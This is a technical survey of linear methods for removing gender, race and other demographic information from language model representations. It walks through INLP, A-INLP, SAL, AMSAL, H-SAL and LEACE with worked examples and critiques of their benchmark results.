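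The two projections combine into $P = I - w_1 w_1^\top - w_2 w_2^\top$, which keeps only the third coordinate. Each value of that coordinate occurs once among the men and once among the women, so every classifier now gets exactly three of the six right.

### The word-vector experiment

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words. They selected 7,500 male and 7,500 female words by their position along the he−she direction, and added 7,500 neutral words with small projections onto it. They held back 30% of the words for testing and ran 35 rounds of INLP with an SVM trained to distinguish the three groups.

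Before the correction, a linear classifier distinguished male words from female ones with 100% accuracy. This is unsurprising because the labels came from a single direction, which the classifier only had to recover. After 35 rounds, accuracy fell to 49.3%, about chance.

A small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender 85.0% of the time, so the vectors still contained gender information in a form that a linear classifier can't use. Another non-linear classifier, an SVM with a radial kernel, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so a single failed attempt to recover an attribute is weak evidence that it is gone. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) similarly describes INLP as removing what a linear classifier can decode, and notes that non-linear classifiers frequently find bias afterwards.

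INLP might have outperformed earlier methods only because it removes more directions. To check this, Ravfogel and colleagues compared ten rounds of INLP with the removal of ten hand-picked directions, the differences within pairs such as she/he and woman/man. A linear classifier's accuracy fell to 54.4% with INLP but only to 80.7% with the hand-picked directions. Those ten included the he−she direction that had defined the labels, so the classifier must have relied on gender information elsewhere in the vectors. The comparison may favor INLP somewhat. If they used the same three-group classifier here, which has three rows of weights, each round could have removed up to three directions, for a total of up to thirty.

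They then repeated the tests Gonen and Goldberg had used to criticise hard debiasing. They sorted the 2,000 most male and 2,000 most female words into two clusters and scored how well the clusters matched gender. The match fell from 100% to 0.31%, whereas after hard debiasing the clusters still matched gender closely. This result adds little to the 49.3%, because k-means, the clustering algorithm they used, always separates two clusters with a flat boundary, just as a linear classifier does. If no linear classifier can recognise gender, such clusters can't match it well either.

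The nearest neighbours changed much less. For each profession in a list, Ravfogel and colleagues measured the share of its 100 nearest neighbours that had originally leaned towards one gender. The correlation between this share and the profession's own original lean fell from 0.852 before INLP to 0.734 after it. They point out that some of the remaining correlation need not be bias. "Chemist" may count as male because it is close to other scientific words that used to lean male, as it should be. Still, the persistence of gendered neighbours was Gonen and Goldberg's main objection to hard debiasing, and INLP only partly resolves it.

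Most ordinary words kept sensible neighbours after the projection. The closest word to "lawyers", for example, was still "attorneys". First names shifted more, often towards a famous person with that name. The nearest neighbour of "Robert" changed from "Richard" to "Pattinson".

### What the later rounds remove

Projection raised the correlation between the word vectors and human similarity ratings on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs, from 0.373 to 0.489. Projection only deletes information, so the improvement was puzzling, including to Ravfogel and colleagues. They suggested that many words have a large gender component that is irrelevant to how similar people find them.

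In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) reproduced the experiment and then removed just one direction, the difference between the average male vector and the average female vector. This brought a linear classifier down to chance, which took INLP 10 to 15 rounds, and left the SimLex score at 0.373. When they then also removed random directions, the score rose as it had with INLP, and most of the improvement on the word-vector version of SEAT appeared too. Those gains therefore seem to come from deleting directions of any kind and to have little to do with gender.

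This also weakens the original paper's claim that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds" of orthogonal directions. The number of rounds depends partly on the classifier. Haghighatkhah and colleagues explain that an SVM's boundary depends mostly on the words closest to the other group, so its direction can miss much of the average difference between the groups. This happened in the first round of the worked example, where the men and women differed on average in the second coordinate but the SVM gave it no weight.

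Unnecessary rounds are harmful because each projection shortens the vectors, and *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that they would eventually shrink to zero. Later methods such as RLACE and LEACE, which *GRADIEND* (2025) describes as INLP's successors, are designed to produce more compact projections.

The number of rounds needed to remove an attribute can also indicate how many directions encode it. *One Bias After Another* runs a single round of INLP on reward models to see whether a bias lies along one direction. It measures the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen biased example above an unbiased one. If one direction captures the bias, this chance should fall to about 0.5, the level of guessing, after one round. For a bias towards long answers in one small model, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, which suggests that the model encodes length along several directions.

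### Labels from Wikipedia

To make INLP task-agnostic, Meade and colleagues used a word list to label sentences from 2.5% of an English Wikipedia dump. For gender, the list has 57 word pairs, such as he/she, actor/actress and policeman/policewoman. They sampled 10,000 sentences each with a male word, a female word and neither. They represented each sentence by the average of the language model's last-layer vectors for its tokens (words or parts of words). They then ran INLP on these representations and used the resulting projection for every later text.

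They trained 80 classifiers each for BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, but only 10 for GPT-2, because more made it unstable. With three groups, 80 rounds can remove up to 240 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Given what Haghighatkhah and colleagues found for word vectors, many of those directions may have little to do with gender.

This recipe is easy to apply to a new model. *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (2025) applies it to the multilingual model Aya-expanse-8B, using 2.5% of Wikipedia in each of several languages.

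### Mentions and stereotypes

These labels depend on whether a sentence contains explicitly gendered words. "The king signed the treaty" is labeled male, while "The nurse signed the form" is labeled neither male nor female, however strongly the model associates nurses with women. In the word-vector experiment, the labels came from a word's position along he−she, so a word could be labeled female because of its associations alone. A classifier trained on the Wikipedia labels learns to detect explicit mentions of gender. Projecting out the classifier's directions reduces a stereotype only to the extent that the model encodes the stereotype along those directions.

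Averaging over tokens makes explicit mentions easy to detect, because the vector for "she" is part of the average. Once the early rounds have removed that signal, later classifiers have to use other differences between the groups of sentences. These may well include stereotypes, for instance if sentences with female words are more often about family, but some are probably ordinary differences in content. Many of the sentences with no gendered word will be about places, species or machines, so a classifier can identify them by detecting whether a sentence is about a person. Removing that distinction does not improve fairness and could hurt performance on many tasks.

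The race labels are cruder. The list has only six triples. Three describe people, such as black/white/asian, and three contain only place names, such as africa/europe/asia. A sentence about exports from Europe or about white wine gets the same label as one about a white defendant.

Meade and colleagues found that INLP hardly changed the average SEAT scores of BERT and GPT-2 for race. One hypothesis is that this is due to the word list, because classifiers trained on such labels find directions for geography and colour instead of race. Two of their other results suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. The religion list also has six triples, with much less ambiguous words such as rabbi/priest/imam, and INLP had little effect on the religion scores either. When they trained GPT-2 further on text in which they had swapped words from the same race list, its SEAT score for race fell sharply,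 so the list was good enough for at least one method. A proper test of the hypothesis would be to run INLP with several race lists and keep everything else the same.

### Projection during text generation

GPT-2's instability probably has to do with how it chooses its next token. It computes a context vector $f(c)$ for the text so far, $c$, and scores every token $w$ in its vocabulary by the dot product of $f(c)$ with that token's vector $e(w)$. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021) observed that these dot products are close together, so a small change in the context vector can change the probabilities a lot. When they applied INLP at full strength, rare and irrelevant tokens became likely.

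Their solution, autoregressive INLP (A-INLP), mixes the projected predictions with the original ones. At each step it computes

$$\hat{p}(w \mid c) = \frac{\exp\left(e(w)^\top P f(c)\right)}{\sum_{v} \exp\left(e(v)^\top P f(c)\right)}$$

where $P$ is the INLP projection and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It then combines the result with the original model's prediction $p^*$:

$$p(w \mid c) = \alpha\, \hat{p}(w \mid c) + (1 - \alpha)\, p^*(w \mid c)$$

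With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary GPT-2, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is plain INLP.

The user can fix $\alpha$, or vary it with the text so that the correction is strong only where a biased word is likely to come next. To vary it, Liang and colleagues first list bias-sensitive tokens. They estimate a bias subspace from GloVe vectors of pairs such as he/she, as in hard debiasing, and select the tokens whose vectors have the largest projections onto it. For gender these include "captain", "commander", "midwife" and "socialite". When they tried GPT-2's own token vectors instead, "the" and "in" came out as strongly male.

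At each step, let $V'$ be the bias-sensitive tokens among the model's $k$ most likely next tokens, and let $q(w)$ between 0 and 1 measure how far token $w$ extends into the bias subspace. Then

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{w \in V'} p^*(w \mid c)\, q(w)}{\sum_{w \in V'} p^*(w \mid c)}$$

Suppose $V'$ contains "nurse", with probability 0.10 and $q = 0.8$, and "captain", with probability 0.02 and $q = 0.5$. Then $\alpha = (0.08 + 0.01)/0.12 = 0.75$. If the projection lowers the probability of "nurse" to 0.04, its probability in the mixture is $0.75 \times 0.04 + 0.25 \times 0.10 = 0.055$.

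Liang and colleagues intend $\alpha$ to be large when many of the likely tokens are bias-sensitive, but the formula doesn't quite do that. It averages $q$ over the sensitive tokens, so $\alpha$ stays at 0.75 even if "nurse" and "captain" both become a hundred times less likely. A single improbable but strongly gendered candidate can therefore cause a strong correction.

The training data for the classifiers also differ from Meade and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences. They combine simple templates, natural sentences containing bias-sensitive tokens, and fragments of those sentences, since GPT-2 has to make predictions from unfinished text. Because the token list includes words like "midwife", the labels capture some associations as well as explicit mentions. Variety in the training data mattered, as it did for SentenceDebias. A gender classifier trained on templates alone was 91.4% accurate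 on templates but only 53.6% accurate on natural sentences. Training on all three sources raised accuracy on natural sentences to 63.7%, which is still low, so the classifier may not reliably identify which directions to remove.

Liang and colleagues report improvements on several measures. StereoSet gives a stereotype score, the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped wording, so 50 is ideal. It also gives a language modelling score, the percentage in which the model prefers a meaningful wording to an irrelevant one. The best reported settings gave these results:

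| | Stereotype score | Language modelling score |
|---|---|---|
| Religion, GPT-2 | 58.02 | 88.46 |
| Religion, plain INLP | 50.16 | 86.64 |
| Religion, A-INLP | 49.98 | 88.55 |
| Gender, GPT-2 | 62.67 | 93.28 |
| Gender, A-INLP | 60.56 | 91.68 |

For religion, plain INLP removed the measured preference just as well, and the mixing mainly preserved language quality. For gender, the improvement was small and came with some loss of quality.

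They also used a classifier that rates how favourably a text portrays a person. The difference between men and women in the share of negative portrayals fell from 0.160 to 0.003 on prompts about how others regard someone, and from 0.084 to 0.034 on prompts about occupations. Human raters saw less of a change. On a five-point scale, the average fairness of sentences about religious groups rose from 3.93 to 4.00, and the difference between sentences about different groups fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

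A-INLP can remove useful context along with bias. In "The man performing surgery is a", the model should still predict "doctor" because of the surgery, however it treats "man". Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers also pick up such context, since they could not ensure that their groups of sentences differed only in gender or religion. More rounds of projection reduced bias further but made the language worse. They also tried replacing INLP with a fixed bias subspace like the one in hard debiasing. This changed the predictions less, so it did less damage but also removed less bias.

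*Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022), which proposes a competing method, found a clearer loss of quality. It scored text generated from gender prompts with MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human writing. GPT-2 scored between 0.387 and 0.416 over four sets of results, and A-INLP scored between 0.307 and 0.351.

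## Finding directions without demographic labels

INLP needs a group label for each training text, and SentenceDebias needs a word list instead. Sometimes neither is available. A company may never have asked its users about their ethnicity, or privacy law may stop it from storing the answers, and word lists are hard to draw up for attributes such as age. But *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models infer users' demographics from stereotyped cues in conversation, even when users don't state them, and that these inferences affect the models' responses.

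H-SAL is a variant of spectral attribute removal (SAL), an earlier method that uses demographic labels. H-SAL replaces those labels with text the user wrote.

### Spectral attribute removal

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, designed SAL to compute all its directions in one step, without training any classifiers. Let $x_i$ be the representation of text $i$, and $z_i$ a vector that encodes its attribute, for example $+1$ for male and $-1$ for female, or one coordinate per group if there are several. After subtracting the averages of both, SAL computes their cross-covariance matrix, which records how each coordinate of the representation varies with each coordinate of the attribute:

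$$\Omega = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i z_i^\top$$

Singular value decomposition then factors this matrix as $\Omega = U \Sigma V^\top$. The first columns of $U$ and $V$ are the unit vectors $u$ and $v$ for which $u \cdot x$ and $v \cdot z$ have the highest covariance. Each later pair does the same among directions orthogonal to the earlier ones, and the singular values on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ give the size of each covariance. SAL projects out the first $k$ columns of $U$:

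$$x' = \left(I - U_{1:k} U_{1:k}^\top\right) x$$

When two groups of equal size are coded $+1$ and $-1$, $\Omega$ is a single column equal to half the difference between the groups' average vectors. SAL then removes the same direction that Haghighatkhah and colleagues used to match INLP on word vectors. For the six sentences in the worked example of INLP, $\Omega = (1, \tfrac{1}{3}, 0)$, and removing that direction gives men and women the same average vector. A classifier that uses only the sign of the second coordinate still classifies four of the six sentences correctly, so equal averages don't always reduce accuracy to chance.

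Shao and colleagues choose the smallest $k$ for which the ratio of the first singular value to the next unremoved one exceeds a set threshold. In theory, removing one direction should be enough for two groups. In their word-vector experiment, however, removing one direction left a linear classifier at 100% accuracy, and removing two brought it down to 50.2%. A likely explanation is that the code used one coordinate per group and didn't subtract the averages. The first direction would then mostly capture what all the word vectors have in common, and only the second would capture gender.

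On BERT representations of the biographies, removing two directions with SAL reduced the TPR gap from 0.21 to 0.09 and accuracy from 0.80 to 0.78. INLP reduced the gap further, to 0.06, but accuracy fell to 0.69. The SAL result may overstate how well the method works. When the same group repeated the experiment for their AMSAL paper, estimating the directions from 30,000 biographies, SAL with the true gender labels reduced the gap only from 0.20 to 0.18.

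SAL can also work with relatively few labels. Shao and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on 100,000 tweets, only 5,000 of which were labeled as African-American or Standard American English. In the most skewed version of the data, SAL with two directions reduced the TPR gap from 0.40 to 0.17, while accuracy fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. INLP reduced the gap further, to 0.08, but its accuracy was 0.57, not far above guessing.

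### Guessing the labels

AMSAL, which works from the rough share of each group in the population, extends SAL with a loop:

1. Assign attribute values to the texts at random.
2. Compute $\Omega$ from this assignment and take its singular value decomposition.
3. Reassign the values to maximise the total match between texts and attributes, $\sum_i (U_{1:k}^\top x_i) \cdot (V_{1:k}^\top z_{\pi(i)})$, where $\pi(i)$ is the value assigned to text $i$. Keep the size of each group within 20–30% of its known share.
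4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, up to a hundred times, then remove the directions as in SAL.

Shao and colleagues ran the loop from three random starting points and kept the solution with the highest total match.

They justify the loop with a proof that, in a large sample, the correct assignment very probably gives larger singular values than a random one. But the proof doesn't show that the correct assignment gives the largest singular values of all possible assignments. If the texts differ more by topic or mood than by gender, grouping them that way may give larger values.

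AMSAL's accuracy at guessing labels depends heavily on the data. On word vectors labeled by their position along he−she, it recovered every label. K-means clustering did too, and Shao and colleagues conclude that this standard test is trivially easy. On BERT representations of the biographies, AMSAL guessed 85% of the genders correctly and reduced the TPR gap to 0.18, the same gap SAL reached with the true labels. On simpler representations that average word vectors, it guessed only about 55% correctly.

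AMSAL failed badly on tweets in which race and sentiment were both evenly split. The groups it guessed matched the writers' race only 55–59% of the time, but matched the tweets' sentiment 74–76% of the time. It therefore removed information about sentiment, the label the task predicts, and sentiment accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.52. The TPR gap rose from 0.14 to 0.17. Using true race labels for 20% of the tweets to select the best assignment hardly helped.

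Shao and colleagues report that the problem was much smaller when 80% of the tweets had the same sentiment and race was still evenly split, because group sizes then distinguish sentiment from race. However, while AMSAL reduced the gap from 0.06 to 0.04, the macro F1 score, which weights both sentiments equally, fell from 0.66 to 0.49, close to the 0.444 that a classifier would score by always predicting the more common sentiment.

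### Self-descriptions in place of labels

H-SAL doesn't guess labels. It assumes that each text comes with some free text about its author, such as the "About me" field of an online profile. An encoder turns the self-description into a vector $h_i$, which takes the place of the attribute in the cross-covariance matrix:

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i h_i^\top$$

The remaining steps are the same as in SAL. This substitution is easy because SAL only needs $z_i$ to be a vector, whether or not it encodes a category, whereas INLP needs classes for its classifiers to predict.

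A gender label gives $\Omega$ at most one or two useful directions, but a profile vector has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so the user can remove many more directions. One removal can also reduce bias related to several attributes without anyone having to name them.

The user still has to choose $k$. Shao and colleagues suggest looking for a sharp drop in the singular values and stopping there. If the values decline smoothly, as they did for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics texts, the user can instead decide how much task accuracy to give up and increase $k$ until validation accuracy has fallen by that much. This requires task labels. For their main results they used $k = 50$, which reduced group differences most overall, but finding that out required attribute labels.

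### When a proxy works

H-SAL can only remove information about an attribute if the profile reflects the same part of it that the text does. Shao and colleagues formalise this with a bound on correlations. They first standardise the text, profile and attribute vectors so that the coordinates within each are uncorrelated and have variance one. Let $\rho_{XH}$ be the highest correlation between any direction in the text vectors and any direction in the profile vectors, and define $\rho_{HZ}$ for profile and attribute and $\rho_{XZ}$ for text and attribute in the same way. The profile direction that best matches the text need not be the one that best matches the attribute, so let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them. If the signs agree, then

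$$\rho_{XZ} \ge f\left(\rho_{XH},\, f(\rho_{HZ},\, c)\right), \qquad f(a,b) = \max\left\{0,\; ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\right\}$$

The formula comes from treating a correlation as the cosine of an angle. If the text is at angle $\alpha$ to the profile and the profile is at angle $\beta$ to the attribute, the angle between the text and the attribute is at most $\alpha + \beta$. The formula $f$ is the cosine of that sum.

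The bound is useful only when the correlations are strong. If both are 0.9 and the two profile directions coincide, the text and the attribute must have a correlation of at least 0.62. The bound is zero if both correlations are 0.7, or if both are 0.9 but the profile directions are 60° apart. In the experiments below, classifiers predicted gender from the profiles with at most 75% accuracy, which for two equal groups corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between predicted and true gender. At that level, the bound would be positive only if text and profile had a correlation above 0.87.

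The proof shows that the first direction removed is correlated with the attribute by at least this amount, but it doesn't bound how much information about the attribute remains afterwards.

Shao and colleagues also give cases in which the text's covariance with the proxy profile doesn't reveal how the text depends on the attribute. In one, the text depends on both the attribute and the profile, $X = AZ + BH$, but the two are independent. Suppose an author's nationality affects only the first coordinate of a text vector, and their hobby affects only the second. If profiles mention hobbies but reveal nothing about nationality, H-SAL removes the second coordinate and leaves the first unchanged. In the other case, all three variables are binary, and the text variable is 1 exactly when the attribute and the profile differ. The attribute and the profile can then be correlated even though the text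 has zero covariance with either.

### The Stack Exchange benchmark

To test H-SAL, Shao and colleagues built a dataset from four Stack Exchange communities, where users answer each other's questions: Stack Overflow (programming), Mathematics, Super User (computers) and English. The task is to use a question's title and an answer's text to predict whether the answer was helpful. An answer counts as helpful if its score from other users is at least two, or at least three on English. Half the answers are helpful, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

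Shao and colleagues measured differences between groups for five attributes. They split users into high and low groups for both reputation and engagement, and used the five most frequent countries in each community for country. They inferred gender by matching display names to lists of baby names from England and Wales. For the fifth attribute, they grouped display names into five clusters by similarity. H-SAL uses none of these labels, but they are needed to measure the result. No user appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, so a method can't succeed by memorising individuals.

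The representations came from BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with a simple linear classifier trained on top. The TPR gap here is twice the standard deviation of the groups' true positive rates, combined over the helpful and unhelpful answers by root mean square. With two groups, twice the standard deviation is just the absolute difference. The table gives the gap in percentage points, averaged over the three models, before any removal, after SAL with the true labels, and after H-SAL:

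| Before / SAL / H-SAL | Stack Overflow | Mathematics | Super User | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display name | 4.9 / 2.0 / 1.3 | 4.8 / 2.8 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 4.4 / 2.9 | 9.9 / 9.1 / 6.2 |
| Gender | 0.3 / 0.8 / 1.5 | 2.8 / 2.8 / 1.4 | 11.6 / 11.6 / 10.4 | 9.9 / 9.8 / 9.5 |
| Country | 11.5 / 3.4 / 2.0 | 9.7 / 7.1 / 4.2 | 7.0 / 3.0 / 3.5 | 10.1 / 9.8 / 9.4 |
| Reputation | 8.6 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 11.8 / 1.8 / 1.7 | 8.8 / 3.9 / 3.2 | 9.8 / 4.9 / 4.9 |
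| Engagement | 7.7 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 8.5 / 2.1 / 1.8 | 8.4 / 3.1 / 3.6 | 9.6 / 3.6 / 6.5 |

H-SAL left a smaller gap than SAL in 13 of the 20 cases, the same gap in two and a larger one in five. Removing 50 random directions never changed the gap by more than two points, so the large reductions must depend on which directions H-SAL removes.

The gender results are too noisy to support a conclusion. Super User had only 376 answers for testing gender, and the 95% intervals run from 4.7 to 22.3 before removal and from 4.2 to 21.5 after H-SAL. The intervals for reputation on Stack Overflow are much narrower, from 7.7 to 9.5 before and from 0.1 to 1.3 after. Results can also differ between models in ways the averages don't show. For country on English, H-SAL reduced the gap for BERT from 13.0 to 6.3 but increased it for Llama from 6.5 to 10.9.

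Shao and colleagues suggest that the proxy does better than the label, a surprising result, because the label is only a coarse summary of the many related cues in a profile, such as place names and job titles. This is plausible for country, which classifiers could predict fairly well from the profiles. It is less convincing for display names, where H-SAL's advantage was most consistent. On Stack Overflow, classifiers identified the name cluster from a profile 27–38% of the time, no better than always guessing the largest cluster (38%). H-SAL must have reduced the name gap by removing something other than the clusters, perhaps differences in status or experience that vary between them.

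H-SAL also removed more directions than SAL, 50 compared with at most five. When H-SAL removed only five, it still left smaller gaps than SAL for display names, but larger ones for reputation in every community (2.1 compared with 0.2 on Stack Overflow, for example). So for an attribute with a clear label, using the label is a more efficient way to find the relevant directions than using the profile, and H-SAL makes up for this by removing more of them.

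Removing the extra directions with H-SAL reduced accuracy by 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points, compared with at most 1.3 for SAL. The largest drop was in the country test on Mathematics, from 61.0% to 57.1%, which removed about a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing. A less accurate classifier also has less scope to treat groups differently, which may explain part of the smaller gap. The random control can't rule this out, because it barely reduced accuracy in that test.

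Like AMSAL, H-SAL is not task-agnostic in this experiment. It uses no helpfulness labels, but it estimates the directions from the same kind of texts that the classifier will classify. A task-agnostic version would have to estimate the directions from one collection of texts and profiles, such as Stack Overflow, and still work on a different task.

### Group membership or expertise?

People's self-descriptions often mention things that ought to affect a decision. Two of the paper's example profiles describe a university's director of information technology and someone with a linguistics degree who answers questions about English. Their expertise probably improves their answers. It also affects the text, for instance through correct terminology, so it contributes to the covariance between text and profile. H-SAL treats that covariance the same as covariance due to nationality.

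H-SAL removes information that is useful for the task. On the Stack Overflow answers used for the reputation test, removing 50 profile directions lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, while removing 50 random ones lowered it by 0.4. The lost information could be about expertise, but it could also be about status. The benchmark defines helpfulness by users' votes, and Shao and colleagues warn that reputation can create a halo effect. If voters favour well-known users, removing signs of status will make a classifier predict votes less accurately, even if its predictions match the quality of the answers more closely. Separating the two explanations would require quality ratings from experts who don't know who wrote each answer.

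The objection is stronger against H-SAL than against SAL. A gender label limits the removal to directions along which men and women differ, but the profile used by H-SAL contains whatever the user chose to write. In hiring, a self-description would overlap heavily with the CV, and removing everything in the CV that varies with it could delete the applicant's qualifications. Keeping only the profile's sentences about origin or background would again require someone to decide which words indicate group membership, as with a word list.

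### Two other ways to do without attribute labels

Researchers can create labels artificially for some biases. *Discovering Bias in Latent Space* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies models that favour an answer because of its position. InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images, got 84% of two-option science questions right when the correct answer was always A and 38% when it was always B. The paper's method, SteerFair, takes unlabeled questions with their options in different orders and appends the first option to each question, whether or not it is correct. It does the same for every other position. Each resulting set of examples imitates a model that always chooses one position.

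SteerFair records the outputs of the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different words, and takes the first principal component for each position. It makes these components orthogonal and averages them into one vector $\tilde{v}$ per head. When the model answers a new question, SteerFair subtracts $\alpha \tilde{v}$ from the head's output and rescales the result to the output's original length. Unlike projection, this subtracts the same amount for every input, regardless of how far the head's output extends along $\tilde{v}$. A principal component also has no inherent sign, and the published formulas don't specify one, so it isn't clear from them why the subtraction should reduce the bias instead of increasing it.

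The method often reduced the bias. For InstructBLIP on the science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across answer positions fell from 0.213 to 0.092, and average accuracy stayed at about 56%. On yes/no questions about image captions, the standard deviation fell from 0.242 to 0.006, but accuracy was 50.3%, so the model had become consistent but was no better than guessing. Adila and colleagues also transferred directions between two sets of yes/no questions. This worked very well for one model on the caption questions, but transferring the other way reduced InstructBLIP's score from 1,176 to 844 and made its answers less consistent. The method is hard to extend to demographic bias because the user has to imitate the bias with a simple rule, such as always choosing A, and there is no equally simple way to produce examples of a model favouring one nationality.

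Masoudian, Frohman and colleagues (2024), in *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization*, use task labels instead. While fine-tuning a model, they add a penalty for the distance between each text's vector and the centre of its class:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{r} \lVert x_{ir} - c_i \rVert + L_{\text{centre}}$$

Here $x_{ir}$ is the vector of text $r$ in class $i$, and $c_i$, the centre of class $i$, is a running average of the vectors in that class. The last term trains the classifier to recognise the centres. If every nurse's biography had the same vector, nobody could use the vectors to tell male nurses from female ones. The method compresses all variation within a class, whatever the cause, without identifying or deleting any direction.

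With BERT on the biographies, a small neural network could recover gender with 59.2% accuracy after this training, compared with 67.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 61.9% after a comparable adversarial method that used the gender labels. Task accuracy was almost unchanged, at 84.0% against 84.3%. On a hate speech dataset, accuracy in recovering race fell from 93.3% to 66.7%. Masoudian and colleagues measured what a classifier could recover from the vectors, not the TPR gap, so these figures don't show how the decisions changed. The penalty also can't remove differences between classes. If most nurses in the data are women, a classifier can still guess gender well from a vector that identifies someone as a nurse.

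## What linear removal guarantees and what it leaves behind

INLP and SAL both try to stop linear classifiers from recovering an attribute. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that this goal, called linear guardedness, is met exactly when every group has the same average representation, and they derived the smallest edit that achieves this. The proof depends on measuring a classifier by its loss, the penalty that training minimises, rather than its accuracy.

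### Why equal averages are the condition

Let $x$ be a representation, $z$ its attribute label, and $b + Ax$ the scores that a linear classifier with intercept $b$ gives to the groups. A loss $L$ is convex if the loss at the average of two scores is never higher than the average of the two losses. The usual losses for logistic regression and support vector machines are convex. The representations linearly guard the attribute if, for every convex loss,

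$$\inf_{A,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\left[L(b + Ax,\, z)\right] = \inf_{b}\ \mathbb{E}\left[L(b,\, z)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the best loss available to a classifier that ignores the text and gives the same scores every time.

If all groups have the same average vector $\mu$, no linear classifier can do better than the best constant guess. Replacing each text's scores from a linear classifier with the average scores of its group can't raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Since the classifier is linear, a group's average scores are the scores of its average vector. Every text therefore gets the same scores, $b + A\mu$, and this constant guess does at least as well as the original classifier.

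Equal averages are also necessary, which is easiest to see for logistic regression with two groups. Suppose a share $p$ of the texts are about women, and the classifier starts from the best constant guess, a probability of $p$ for every text. The gradient of its loss with respect to the weights is then

$$p(1-p)\,(\mu_{\text{men}} - \mu_{\text{women}})$$

Unless the two averages coincide, the gradient is not zero, and a small change in the weights reduces the loss.

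The intercept matters when the groups differ in size. Suppose 90% of the texts are about men and both groups have the average $(5, 0)$. A classifier without an intercept could use the first coordinate in its place and learn to predict "man" most of the time. The vectors would then seem to encode gender, even though the classifier had learned only the proportions.

The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. In the six-sentence example used for INLP and SAL, the sign of the second coordinate still classified four sentences correctly after SAL made the averages equal. Logistic regression wouldn't learn that rule. Two male sentences have a second coordinate of 0.6 and the third has −1.2, so any gain on the first two is lost on the third.

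The same example illustrates a limit of another result in the paper. Belrose and colleagues show that guardedness is equivalent to a form of *statistical parity*, in which every linear score has the same average in every group. Equal average scores do not guarantee equal acceptance rates. If a recruiter accepted everyone whose second coordinate was positive, two of the three men and one of the three women would be accepted.

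### LEACE in three steps

The covariance between one coordinate of $x$ and membership of a group is the group's share of the texts times the difference between the group's average and the overall average for that coordinate. The cross-covariance matrix $\Omega$, which SAL also uses, contains these covariances, so the group averages are equal exactly when $\Omega$ is zero. An edit of the form $Px + b$ changes this matrix to $P\Omega$, so it achieves guardedness if and only if $P\Omega = 0$. SAL meets this condition if it removes enough directions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues' method also meets it by removing the difference between two group averages.

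Many matrices $P$ meet this condition. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) finds the one that changes the representations least:

1. Subtract the overall average $\mu$ and multiply by $W = C^{-1/2}$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the representations. This is called whitening, and it makes all coordinates uncorrelated with variance one. (If some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.)
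2. Project the whitened vector orthogonally onto the column space of $W\Omega$, which contains everything in the whitened vector that covaries with the attribute.
3. Undo the whitening and subtract the result from the original representation.

Writing $Q$ for the projection in step 2, the formula is

$$x' = x - W^{-1} Q\, W (x - \mu)$$

Whitening makes the edit minimal. Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of whitened ones. Guardedness requires dropping the whitened coordinates that covary with the attribute. The others are uncorrelated with those and with each other, so changing their weights would only increase the squared error.

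For two groups, $\Omega$ is a single column $c$, and the formula simplifies to

$$x' = x - \frac{c^\top C^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c^\top C^{-1}c}\; c$$

In the six-sentence example, $c = (1, \tfrac13, 0)$ and $C^{-1}c = (1, 0, 0)$. LEACE therefore subtracts $x_1 \cdot (1, \tfrac13, 0)$, where $x_1$ is the first coordinate, and the male sentence $(1, 1, 1)$ becomes $(0, \tfrac23, 1)$. The three methods compare as follows:

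| | Directions removed | Average squared change | Sentences the sign of the second coordinate still classifies correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 1 | 1.11 | 4 of 6 |
| SAL (orthogonal projection) | 1 | 1.20 | 4 of 6 |
| INLP | 2 | 2.00 | none: the coordinate is zero |

LEACE and SAL both delete the direction $c$, but LEACE uses the correlations between coordinates to set how much of it to subtract from each sentence's representation. This makes LEACE an oblique projection rather than an orthogonal one. An orthogonal projection maps each point to the nearest point in a fixed subspace, but guardedness only determines which direction must be removed, not which subspace the results should lie in.

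Belrose and colleagues prove that LEACE makes the smallest average squared change of any affine edit that achieves guardedness. This holds for every measure of length that comes from an inner product, including those that weight some directions more heavily than others. LEACE may still not be the least harmful edit for a particular task, because even a small change can delete the one feature a classifier needs.

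With $k$ groups, LEACE removes at most $k-1$ directions, so one is enough for two genders. In a test on BERT with 18 parts of speech, it removed 17 directions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, yet a classifier could still predict parts of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. For Meade and colleagues' three groups of Wikipedia sentences, LEACE would remove at most two directions, compared with up to 240 for INLP.

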